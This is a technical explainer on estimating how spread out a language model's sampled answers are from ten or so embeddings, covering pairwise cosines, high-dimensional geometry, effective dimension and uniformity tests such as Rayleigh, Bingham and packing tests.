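# Testing whether a language model's outputs are spread out when only a few samples exist

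## What does it mean to say that a model's answers are spread out?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one, usually with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore produce a different text on every run. *Dispersion* is how much the texts a model would give to one prompt differ from each other. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging when to trust a model, treats uncertainty itself as a kind of dispersion.

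One practical reason to measure spread is the hunch that it can warn of fabrication. A model that has learned a fact should repeat it, while a model that is making something up may well make up something different next time. *UQLM* (2025) describes an open-source library from the health-care company CVS Health that scores responses in this way. Hao (2026) addresses a different concern in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, which is whether an educational test that uses a chatbot stays the same test when the model behind the chatbot changes.

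A model can make the same mistake every time, so low dispersion doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o mini what "AFC" stands for, without the passage on American football that the question came from. The model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", so its answers had zero dispersion, but all of them were counted as wrong.

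### From ten answers to one number

Suppose someone gives a model the same prompt ten times. Each output is a *sample*, and n, the number of samples, is ten. The samples should not influence each other, so van Buuren made a separate call to the model for each one instead of requesting them in a batch.

A second, usually much smaller model, the text encoder, then turns each output into a list of p numbers called its *embedding*. *Distance Is All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) uses an encoder with p = 384; for other encoders, p is several thousand. The encoder is trained to put texts with similar meanings close together, so we can treat outputs as points in p-dimensional space and measure the distances between them.

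The next step divides each embedding by its length, which keeps only its direction. Every embedding then lies at distance one from the origin, on the *unit sphere* (a circle if p is 2, the surface of a ball if p is 3). *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) justifies this step on the ground that it bounds similarities and makes them independent of scale.

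We can compare two of these vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The result is the *cosine* of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Ten samples form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the average over all 45 is the *mean pairwise cosine*. A low value means high dispersion. Some tools compute fewer cosines by comparing one chosen response with each of the others. One of the scores in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) does this and also rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.75. Published numbers can be on either scale, so it is worth checking which one was used.

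The other basic summary is the *resultant length*, which comes from directional statistics, a field that R. A. Fisher opened in 1953 with a paper on the magnetism of Icelandic lava flows. *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (Mardia, 2024) shows that directions need their own methods because the ordinary average of 1° and 359° is 180°, the opposite direction. Averaging the two as unit vectors gives a vector that points to 0°. The resultant length is the length of this average vector, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they cancel out.

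Take three unit vectors in the plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°. The three pairs have cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the mean pairwise cosine is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. In coordinates the vectors are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). They add up to (1, 1.73), which has length 2, and dividing by three gives a resultant length of 0.67. The two numbers are tied together. Writing R for the resultant length and c for the mean pairwise cosine,

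R² = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

When n = 3 and c = 1/6, the right-hand side is 4/9, and its square root is again 0.67. So for a fixed n, either number determines the other.

Published work and working tools mostly use between five and twenty samples, because each sample requires a full generation and a monitor must repeat the sampling for every prompt it checks. The code example in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), the companion paper to the CVS Health library, uses five. The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of samples, from 10 at n = 5 to 190 at n = 20. How much this matters depends on the comparison method. With embeddings, the comparisons take very little compute, and generation accounts for most of the total. In *Embedding Trust*, Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025) scored 20 responses of about 500 words in 1.8 seconds with embeddings, compared with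 302 seconds for a method that checks responses against each other claim by claim. They left out another method because ten responses typically contained over 600 distinct claims, which meant about 6,000 model calls for a single topic.

Some people in the field also feel that ten samples are enough. The web post that accompanies *Embedding Trust* reports that the score's ability to predict factual accuracy levels off at about ten samples. That result is about prediction across many topics, and it doesn't show how close the score from one set of ten samples comes to the true value for a single prompt. Offline research can use more samples. Hao collected 100 replies to each of 61 messages from four models under two conditions, for a total of 48,800 replies.

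### The distribution behind the set

The ten outputs matter mainly as evidence of what the model would do if someone asked it again. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating each output's embedding as one draw from a probability distribution over points in space, defined by sampling from the model at a given temperature and embedding the results. The scatter of the ten embeddings only estimates the dispersion of that distribution.

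A small example shows how far the mean pairwise cosine of a sample can be from the true value for the distribution. Suppose a model gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and the encoder puts A and B at right angles. The cosine between two new outputs is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the true value is 0.5. In a sample of five outputs, all five agree with probability 1/16, and the mean pairwise cosine is 1. With probability 5/16 they split four to one, so six of the ten pairs match and the mean is 0.6. Otherwise they split three to two and the mean is 0.4, so no sample of five has a mean of exactly 0.5.

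Statisticians describe such errors by their *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of the estimate over many repeated sets. It is zero here because 1, 0.6 and 0.4, weighted by their probabilities, average to exactly 0.5. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average. Here it is 0.025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.16.

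The example has a true value only because everything that shapes the distribution is fixed. For a real model, that means the model version, prompt, temperature, encoder and length limit. Changing any of them gives a different quantity to estimate.

Temperature is the setting people usually adjust to change how spread out a model's answers are. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Dispersion often rises with temperature, but by amounts that vary greatly between models. In a word-association task at T = 2, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports an average variability of 33.8 for Mistral, 27.5 for Llama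 and only 2.6 for Qwen, against 38.4 for people. Dispersion can also fall at higher temperatures. In the conversations between models that *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) examines, intermediate temperatures generally gave the most semantic movement within a run, and a temperature of zero did not remove the differences between runs.

Users can no longer choose the temperature on some recent commercial models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any non-default value. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the parameter unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model deliberates before answering, is "none", and GPT-6 Astra does not offer "none". Reasoning effort then helps define the distribution. It is hard to hold fixed across models, because Anthropic changed the token allocation for each effort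 level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" is a different setting on each. The length limit on Opus 5 also covers both the deliberation and the visible answer, so a long deliberation can leave the answer cut short.

The prompt includes any earlier conversation, which can change the replies considerably. In Hao's data, two replies by the same model to the same message, with no chat history, had an average cosine of 0.75 to 0.78. A reply with the history and a reply without it had a typical cosine of only 0.40 to 0.45. Pooling both kinds of reply would make the model look far more scattered than it is under either condition.

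All those cosines also come from one encoder. The table shows that the set-ups in the literature have little in common. For example, *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) fits a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere to the embeddings and scores how wide it is.

| Work | Samples per prompt | Temperature | Encoder | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 | 1 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | answers to science and maths questions |
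| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 10 | fixed for each model | e5-large-v2 (text-only tasks) | free-form answers |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 10 or 20 | 0.7 | several | about 500 words |
| Hao | 100 | 0.7 for one model, not settable for three | text-embedding-3-large | chat replies |
| van Buuren | 10 | 0.7 | none; compares the words | 1 to 3 words |

A mean pairwise cosine of 0.7 in one row and 0.7 in another need not describe equally scattered models.

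### Evenness, distance and the number of kinds

Even with every setting fixed, "spread out" can mean that the points fill the sphere evenly, that two outputs are far apart on average, or that the model gives many distinct kinds of answer. People easily confuse these meanings, and outputs can be spread out in one sense but not another.

Suppose one set of ten points is spaced evenly around a circle, 36° apart, and another has five points at the top and five at the bottom. The vectors cancel in both sets, so the resultant length is 0. The mean pairwise cosine is −1/9 in both, since Nguyen and colleagues prove that it must equal −1/(n − 1) whenever the average vector is zero. The two sets are therefore equally dispersed by average distance, but the first is as even as ten points can be and contains ten different answers, while the second leaves almost the whole circle empty and contains only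 two. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) includes a score that counts groups of equivalent answers and converts the count into a confidence from 0 to 1. If each direction is its own group, the score is 0 for the evenly spaced set and 0.89 for the other.

Text encoders rarely place answers in exactly opposite directions. In a more realistic example, a model gives ten answers, five recommending surgery and five recommending waiting. The cosine is 0.95 between answers in the same group and 0.2 between answers in different groups. There are 20 pairs within groups and 25 between them, so the mean pairwise cosine is (20 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.2) / 45 = 0.53. A model that gives ten different recommendations, with a cosine of 0.53 between every pair, has the same score, although a doctor would want to know which of the two models they were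 using.

Experiments also show that the distance between outputs can increase without much change in the number of kinds. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that a higher temperature increased the cosine distance between stories but left the diversity of genres largely unchanged. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23.

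Counting the kinds of output requires a rule for when two outputs are the same. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are different strings but the same answer. Van Buuren counts matching strings after some tidying, while semantic entropy, a widely used score, groups outputs by meaning first. The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone checking prices would count "10 cents" and "$0.10" as one kind, but they would be two kinds to someone checking whether a model follows a formatting instruction.

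Classical statistics has studied the question about evenness most. It compares the data with the *uniform distribution*, under which a point is equally likely to land anywhere on the sphere. A uniformity test takes this distribution as its *null hypothesis*, the assumption we keep unless the data make it implausible. The test's *power* is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a given departure from uniformity is real.

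Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their score, semantic isotropy, as measuring uniformity on the sphere, but their formal condition for perfect isotropy is much weaker. It requires only that every pair of outputs has a cosine of zero. Suppose a model picks at random from 100 fixed answers, all at right angles to each other in a space of several hundred dimensions. In 63% of sets of ten, no answer repeats. Every cosine in such a set is zero, so the isotropy score is at its maximum, even though the model's outputs occupy just 100 points on the sphere. A test that looks for pairs with high cosines would find none in those sets and would not reject the null hypothesis.

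## What do ten random directions look like in hundreds of dimensions?

Ten random directions in several hundred dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles to each other, like the fixed answers in the last example. We need to know which cosines occur by chance to judge whether a measured cosine is small or large.

### The cosine between two random directions

Take two independent directions from the uniform distribution. The sphere looks the same from every side, so we can turn it until the first direction points straight up. The cosine r is then the height of the second point. All points at height r form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − r²), and the size of its surface is proportional to that radius raised to the power p − 2. The original sphere also slopes at that height, so a thin band around it is wider than its vertical thickness by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). Multiplying the two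 gives the density of the cosine, which Jiang and Pham (2025), in *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres*, write with its constant:

f(r) = Γ(p/2) / (√π · Γ((p − 1)/2)) · (1 − r²)^((p − 3)/2).

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, and the fraction only makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent determines the shape of the distribution. It is −1/2 on a circle, where cosines near 1 and −1 are the most common, and 0 on an ordinary sphere, where every cosine is equally likely. At p = 768 it is 382.5, and the density at a cosine of 0.1 is only 2% of the density at 0.

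The density is the same at r and −r, so the mean is 0. The variance is therefore the expected value of r². The squares of a unit vector's p coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/p. The cosine is one of these coordinates (the height), so its variance is 1/p. *ABID* (2020), which measures the dimension of data from angles, gets the same result by using the fact that (1 + r)/2 follows a beta distribution with variance 1/(4p).

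| Dimensions p | Standard deviation of the cosine | Angles between 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 18° to 162° |
| 384 | 0.051 | 84° to 96° |
| 768 | 0.036 | 86° to 94° |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 88° to 92° |

The last three rows are common sizes for text embeddings. Most of the change happens well before these sizes. Going from 384 dimensions to 3,072 divides the standard deviation by less than three.

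### Ten points at the corners of a simplex

The squared distance between two points on the unit sphere is 2 − 2r, where r is the cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine near 0 means a distance near √2, or about 1.41. *Measuring spatial uniformity with the hypersphere chord length distribution* (Sidiropoulos, 2020) shows that the median distance between random points is √2 in every dimension. The variance of the distance shrinks as the dimension grows, from 0.379 on a circle to 0.096 in six dimensions and about 0.0007 in 768 dimensions.

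Among ten random points on the unit sphere in three dimensions, the closest two are typically about 0.3 apart and the farthest two almost 2. In 768 dimensions, these distances are about 1.36 and 1.47, so the ten points nearly form a *regular simplex*, a shape whose corners are all equally far from each other. A regular simplex with three corners is an equilateral triangle, and one with four is a regular tetrahedron.

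*Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) proved that this happens for a much wider class of data. The paper fixes the sample size n and lets the number of dimensions p grow, the reverse of most statistical theory. For vectors whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, the lengths approach √p, the distances between points approach √(2p), and the angles approach 90°. After division by √p, the points approach the corners of a regular simplex, and almost all the remaining randomness is in the simplex's orientation.

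For other distributions they treat the coordinates of a data vector as the start of an endless series and impose three conditions:

- The fourth moments of the coordinates are bounded, which excludes very heavy tails.
- The average variance of the coordinates approaches a positive constant, so that new coordinates keep adding variation.
- Coordinates far apart in the series are almost unrelated.

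The last condition is hard to apply to embeddings because their coordinates have no natural order. Murtagh (2018), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, describes a milder condition that Ahn, Marron, Muller and Chi found later. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the data along its principal directions (the perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated), then Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² must approach zero as p grows. This means that no direction may keep a fixed share of the total variance.

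Convergence is slower than one might expect from the theorem. Murtagh sampled triangles from 100 normally distributed points and counted how many were equilateral to within two degrees. The share was 1% in 20 dimensions, 14% in 200, 77% in 2,000 and 98% in 20,000. Most text encoders use between 200 and 2,000 dimensions, so even ideal data would form a slightly irregular simplex.

### Averages gain and neighbours lose

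When all the cosines are close to zero, a small shift in their average is easy to detect. Suppose a model's outputs lean slightly towards one direction, so that the true mean pairwise cosine is 0.02 instead of 0. Under the uniform distribution, the 45 cosines from ten samples are uncorrelated, and at p = 768 their average has a standard deviation of 0.036/√45, or 0.0054. The lean therefore moves the average by 3.7 standard deviations. In three dimensions the standard deviation would be 0.086, too large to detect the same lean from ten samples. This helps the Rayleigh test, which Jiang and Pham write as a rescaled sum of these cosines.

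The distance between the two closest points is much less useful than the average for detecting the same lean. The lean reduces this distance from about 1.357 to 1.342, but its standard deviation from one set of ten to the next is about 0.0125, so the shift is only about 1.2 standard deviations. The lean barely changes each cosine, and the closest pair depends mostly on chance. The average is more sensitive because it combines the small shifts of all 45 pairs.

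Hall and colleagues found a more extreme version of this when they compared rules for deciding which of two populations a new point comes from. In one simulation, the first population was loose, with a variance of 20 per coordinate, and the second was tight, with a variance of 4. Their means differed by an average squared distance of μ² per coordinate. In high dimensions, the squared distance per coordinate approaches 20 + 20 = 40 between two loose points and 20 + 4 + μ² between a loose point and a tight one. So unless μ² exceeds 16, the nearest neighbour of a new loose point is a tight point, and the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies it. A rule that compares the new point with each group's average needs only μ² > 1 when there are 16 points per group, because averaging removes most of the scatter of individual points. In the simulation with 1,000 dimensions, the error rates changed near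 both predicted values of μ².

Nearest neighbours also become less stable in high dimensions. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, drew 500 points at a time from several artificial distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension grows, the gap between the best and second-best match narrows, so a smaller disturbance can swap them. For a set of model outputs, a change of wording could be such a disturbance. The experiments used no real embeddings, in order to isolate the effect of dimension.

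Volume has a similar problem. Ten unit vectors span a ten-dimensional box with slanted sides, whose volume is 1 if they are all at right angles and smaller otherwise. The volume is typically about 0.97 for ten uniform directions at p = 768, and exactly 1 for ten different answers from the list of 100. Volume still distinguishes a tight set from a loose one, but it hardly distinguishes these two distributions.

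Density estimates do worse still, since they depend on how many points lie near a given place. The region within 60° of a point covers a quarter of an ordinary sphere. In 768 dimensions it covers less than one part in 10⁴⁹, and even the region within 80° covers less than a millionth. Ten samples therefore leave almost every point on the sphere with no sample nearby, whatever distribution they came from.

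### Real embeddings vary along fewer directions

All the figures so far are for points that vary equally in all p directions. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, argue that real data don't vary this way. They call the near-orthogonal picture "rather degenerate" and point out that it conflicts with the manifold hypothesis, the widely held view that data with many coordinates lie on or near a shape with few dimensions. If every dataset turned into a simplex, methods for finding such shapes would find nothing.

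Their alternative starts by counting dimensions as the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, a quantity called p_int. For independent vectors with mean zero, they prove that the largest departure from the simplex is of order √(log n / p_int), which does not involve the nominal p. They then let each point depend on a hidden variable and show that the cosines approach values that are set by that variable and need not be zero. In a toy example with 1,000 points, where the hidden variable is a position on a circle, the circle is hard to see in 3 dimensions but clear in 20.

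For a language model, the hidden variable could be which answer it gives. The earlier model splits evenly between surgery and waiting, with cosines of 0.95 within groups and 0.2 between them. Two new outputs have an expected cosine of 0.575, so the average embedding has a squared length of 0.575 and the total variance is 1 − 0.575 = 0.425. The variance along the line between the two groups is (0.95 + 0.95 − 2 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.375. The count is therefore 0.425 / 0.375, or about 1.1, even if the encoder has 3,072 dimensions. Such outputs form two clumps, and increasing p will not turn them into a simplex.

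The older work conflicts with this less than it may seem. Hall and colleagues already covered the case of two populations, in which distances within and between groups settle at different values. When Murtagh placed 100 points in each of two well-separated clusters in 20,000 dimensions, about three quarters of the triangles were isosceles with a short base and about a quarter were equilateral. Two separate simplexes would produce these proportions, because three points picked at random all come from the same cluster about a quarter of the time. Sansford and colleagues' objection applies mainly to people who take p from an encoder's documentation and assume the rest.

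### Effective dimension

For uniform directions in p dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 1/p, so p is one divided by the mean squared cosine. We can calculate the same quantity for any set of vectors with mean zero. We call it the *effective dimension*, and it is a better number to use than p. Text encoders give even quite different answers to one prompt a high cosine, so we first centre real embeddings by subtracting their average.

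The effective dimension depends on how the variance is distributed over the principal directions. Multiplying two independent centred vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up gives a number whose expected square is λ₁² + λ₂² + …, while the expected squared length of each vector is λ₁ + λ₂ + …. If the lengths don't vary much, the mean squared cosine is therefore about Σλ² / (Σλ)², and

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

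This is the *participation ratio*, one divided by the quantity in the milder condition for the simplex. If 50 directions have equal variance and the others have none, it is 50.

If an encoder has 768 dimensions but the outputs vary equally along only 50 of them, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 instead of 0.036.

| For random directions | 768 dimensions | 50 effective dimensions |
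|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one cosine | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Distances between 95% of pairs | 1.36 to 1.46 | 1.20 to 1.60 |
| Standard deviation of the mean of 45 cosines | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Chance that a cosine exceeds 0.2 | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 12 |

With 50 effective dimensions, three or four of the 45 pairs in an ordinary set of ten outputs would have a centred cosine above 0.2 by chance. Judged by the nominal number of dimensions, a single cosine of 0.2 would seem to be overwhelming evidence that two outputs are related. The earlier lean of 0.02, which was 3.7 standard deviations by the previous calculation, is less than one standard deviation with 50 effective dimensions.

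This mistake is easy to make. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses a cosine of 0.108 as its threshold for significance in embedding spaces. That is three standard deviations at p = 768, and over 99.7% of uniform random pairs fall within it. If the embeddings had 50 effective dimensions, about 45% of unrelated pairs would fall outside that threshold.

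*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements for model outputs. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, with 50 samples per model and topic, and embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which has 1,536 dimensions. The participation ratio of the 750 answers to each prompt averaged 13.8 across topics. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.27 for the centred cosines, about ten times the 0.026 for random directions in 1,536 dimensions.

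Other ways of counting dimensions give higher numbers for the same data because they give more weight to the many weak directions. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, was 43.7, and capturing 90% of the variance required 60 to 110 directions. The participation ratio is the right measure here because the spread of the cosines depends on the squares of the variances. For a single model, the effective rank averaged only 17.4, and the participation ratio can never exceed the effective rank.

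*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) reports participation ratios of 15.7, 16.6 and 16.3 for encoders with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. These figures should carry less weight. The texts were Wikipedia sentences, which cover far more subjects than answers to one prompt, yet 17 or 18 directions held 95% of the variance. Together, that count and the participation ratios imply that about 17 directions hold almost equal variance and the rest hold almost none, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found a smooth decline.

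A low effective dimension also requires the outputs to lie along the same few directions. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) tests this with artificial sparse embeddings, in which a few coordinates carry most of each vector. When different vectors relied on different coordinates, the distances between them still became nearly equal as the dimension p grew. The distances stayed distinguishable only when the important coordinates overlapped.

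The effective dimension also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the participation ratio rose from 13.8 to 44.8 with the same encoder and topics. A monitor would need to estimate the effective dimension for the kind of prompt it checks, and ten samples are too few. Once we subtract their average, ten points span at most nine directions, so their participation ratio cannot exceed 9 even if the true value is 50 or 500.

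## Which tests of uniformity work with more dimensions than samples?

A uniformity test does not need an estimate of the effective dimension, because its null hypothesis specifies the whole distribution, in which every direction in all p dimensions is equally likely. John Michell made an early argument of this kind in 1767, when he claimed that the night sky had too many close groups of stars for an even scatter (Reverbel, 2026, *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere*). Most of the classical theory covers cases like his, with many stars in three dimensions, but a monitor has perhaps ten outputs in 768 dimensions.

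The main tests all use the cosines between pairs of points. Ten samples give 45 cosines, and the tests differ in whether they use the average cosine, the average squared cosine, the most extreme value or the whole distribution.

### The average cosine

The Rayleigh test, from 1919, looks for a mean direction. Uniform directions nearly cancel out, so a long average vector is evidence against uniformity. The statistic is npR², where R is the resultant length, and the test rejects when it is large. Substituting the earlier formula for R² gives

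npR² = p + p(n − 1)c,

so for given n and p this is simply a test of the mean pairwise cosine c.

If p is fixed and n grows, the central limit theorem makes each of the p coordinates of the average vector roughly normal, with variance 1/(np). The statistic is then a sum of p squared standard normal numbers, so it follows a *chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom*, which has mean p and variance 2p. This argument requires all p coordinates to be jointly normal, so n must be large relative to p. With one sample, for example, R is always 1, so at p = 768 the statistic is exactly 768, whereas the chi-squared distribution has a standard deviation of 39. The statistic's actual standard deviation is √(2p(n − 1)/n), which at p = 768 is 28 for two samples and 37 for ten.

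Ehler and Galanis (2011), in *Frame theory in directional statistics*, give a textbook correction for this. Writing Q for npR², it replaces Q with

(1 − 1/(2n))Q + Q²/(2n(p + 2)),

which reduces the error of the chi-squared approximation from order 1/n to order 1/n². At n = 10 and p = 768 the corrected statistic has a standard deviation of 39.0, almost exactly what the chi-squared distribution requires. But these error orders hold for fixed p, so they don't guarantee anything when p is far larger than n.

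Paindaveine and Verdebout (2016), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, removed the restriction on p. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation of the chi-squared distribution, which gives

(npR² − p) / √(2p) = (n − 1)c√(p/2),

and prove that this approaches a standard normal distribution whenever n and p both grow, however fast p grows. It helps that any two of the cosines are independent under uniformity, even if they share a point. (Three cosines that form a triangle are not jointly independent: if A is close to B and B to C, then A can't be far from C.) The variance of the standardised statistic is therefore exactly (n − 1)/n in every dimension, and p drops out.

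The limit still requires n to grow. In simulations with as few as four samples, Paindaveine and Verdebout found that the statistic looks normal once p is large, which agrees with an older result by Chikuse for fixed n. With four samples, however, its variance is 3/4 instead of 1. They also compared critical values, the thresholds above which a test rejects, and found chi-squared values more accurate than normal ones for 200 and 1,000 samples, but not for 30. For ten samples at p = 768, both are slightly too high. On the standardised scale, the correct critical value at the 5% level is about 1.58, while the chi-squared value is 1.67 and the normal one 1.645. A test that should reject 5% of uniform sets would therefore reject a little over 4%, and about 3.5% with five samples.

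The Rayleigh test is the right choice when outputs lean towards a single direction. With the earlier lean, where the true mean cosine is 0.02, the test rejects uniformity for about 96% of sets of ten outputs if the embeddings vary in all 768 dimensions.

### Squared cosines and axial patterns

Points can also gather at both ends of an axis. The standard model for this is the *Watson distribution*. Its density is proportional to exp(κt²), where t is the cosine of the angle to the axis and κ sets the strength of the pattern. Pairs of points at the same end have positive cosines, which cancel on average with the negative cosines of pairs at opposite ends, so the true mean pairwise cosine is zero however strong the pattern is. The Rayleigh test uses only this mean, so statisticians call it blind to axial patterns.

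In the most extreme axial pattern, each output lands on one of two opposite poles with equal probability. Sets of ten that split 5–5 or 6–4 have a negative mean cosine, so the test does not reject uniformity. It rejects only when the split is 7–3 or more uneven, which happens in 34% of sets. Collecting more samples doesn't raise this rate, which settles near 30%.

The Bingham test, from 1974, squares the cosines first, so opposite directions count as the same. Jiang and Pham write its statistic as

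(p/n) · Σ(r² − 1/p),

where r is the cosine and the sum runs over all pairs. Under uniformity the mean of r² is 1/p, so the statistic is zero on average.

In its original form, the test compares the *scatter matrix*, which records how the points spread along every axis through the origin, with the matrix expected under uniformity, whose p eigenvalues all equal 1/p. *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019) describes the test as rejecting uniformity when the eigenvalues vary too much. With ten samples in 768 dimensions, at most ten eigenvalues are non-zero. Even if the points are uniform, each of those ten is near 0.1 rather than 1/768, so the matrix is far from its expected value. As the sample size grows with p fixed, the test statistic's distribution approaches a chi-squared with (p − 1)(p + 2)/2 degrees of freedom, or 295,295 at p = 768, but no monitor will collect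 enough samples for that approximation to hold.

Paindaveine and Verdebout prove that a standardised version of this statistic is also normal in the limit, however fast or slowly p grows. For ten samples, a chi-squared approximation is better. Each 768r² is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, so the sum over the 45 pairs is approximately chi-squared with 45 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 61.7 in 5% of cases. The test therefore rejects uniformity when the root-mean-square cosine is above 0.042, compared with 0.036 under uniformity.

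This test detects points that cluster along an axis and points that occupy only some of the available dimensions. It is worse at detecting a lean in one direction. When the mean cosine is 0.02, it rejects uniformity for only about 40% of sets of ten, because squaring makes a small shift much smaller.

The Bingham test misses every non-uniform distribution whose scatter matrix matches that of the uniform distribution. Ehler and Galanis identify these distributions with *tight frames* and give an example from an experiment in which small rods in a flat container lined up in three directions, roughly 60° apart. The alignment is easy to see in the photograph, but the test did not reject uniformity at the 5% level. For three axes exactly 60° apart, the average squared cosine between pairs, counting each axis with itself, is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, the same as for an even scatter in the plane.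 The test would also miss a model that produced 768 answers equally often, all at right angles to each other.

It is not the most powerful test even against a single axis. *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* points out that the test treats all eigenvalues alike, so some of its power goes to detecting patterns with several axes. Using the largest or smallest eigenvalue would be more natural when there is only one axis.

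### The closest pair

The packing test uses only the most extreme cosine. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how the smallest angle among n uniform points in p dimensions behaves. If p is fixed, the smallest angle shrinks to zero as n grows. If p grows faster than log n, it approaches 90°. The fixed-p theory already described the smallest angle badly in the paper's simulations with 50 points in 30 dimensions.

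For large p, Jiang and Pham write the test statistic as

p · max r² − 4 log n + log log n.

In the limit, the probability that the statistic is at most x is exp(−e^(−x/2)/√(8π)), which gives a 5% critical value of 2.72. The constant 1/√(8π) is twice the one Cai and colleagues give for the smallest angle alone, because squaring the cosines also counts pairs that are nearly opposite. The limit requires p to be much larger than (log n)², which is only 5.3 at n = 10. With n = 10 and p = 768, the test rejects uniformity when the absolute value of any cosine exceeds 0.120. Treating the 45 cosines as independent normal variables gives a cutoff of 0.117, which is more accurate for so few samples.

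The packing test is the test for near-duplicates. Suppose two of ten otherwise uniform outputs have a cosine of 0.3. The packing test always rejects, and so does the Bingham test, because that pair alone adds 768 × 0.09 = 69 to a sum whose rejection threshold is 61.7. The mean cosine rises by only 0.3/45, or 0.007, so the Rayleigh test rejects about a third of the time.

The packing test rejects only about 15% of sets with the lean of 0.02, which barely moves the closest pair. It also performs badly in Jiang and Pham's simulations, both when samples favor a single direction and when they favor an axis.

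### Sobolev tests

In 1975 Giné put the Rayleigh and Bingham tests into one large family, now called *Sobolev tests*. Each test passes the cosines through a series of polynomials h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, one for each degree, and adds up the results with chosen weights. In Reverbel's notation the statistic is

S = (1/n) · Σᵢⱼ Σₖ vₖ² hₖ(rᵢⱼ),

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each point with itself. The degree-1 polynomial is pr, and using it alone gives the Rayleigh test. The degree-2 polynomial is p(p + 2)/2 · (r² − 1/p), which gives the Bingham test. Odd degrees respond to differences between opposite sides of the sphere, and even degrees to patterns that look the same from both sides.

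As n grows with p fixed, the null distribution approaches that of a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, one per degree. At p = 768, their degrees of freedom rise from 768 for degree 1 to 295,295 for degree 2 and about 76 million for degree 3.

A Sobolev test with finitely many non-zero weights always misses some departures from uniformity. A test with a non-zero weight on every degree eventually detects any fixed departure as the sample size n grows, but its statistic rarely has a simple formula. Jupp proposed a compromise in *Data-driven Sobolev tests of uniformity on compact Riemannian manifolds* (2008), which uses the data to choose the highest degree K to include. The statistic gives weight 1 to every degree up to K, and K is chosen to maximise the statistic minus a penalty of log n for each degree of freedom. As n grows, the probability of choosing K = 1 tends to one under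 uniformity, and the test eventually rejects uniformity under any fixed alternative.

With ten samples in 768 dimensions, the penalty makes this test little more than a Rayleigh test. The penalty for including degree 2 is 295,295 × log 10, or about 680,000, so the test includes it only if the root-mean-square cosine between samples exceeds about 0.38. The Bingham test rejects uniformity when that cosine exceeds 0.042.

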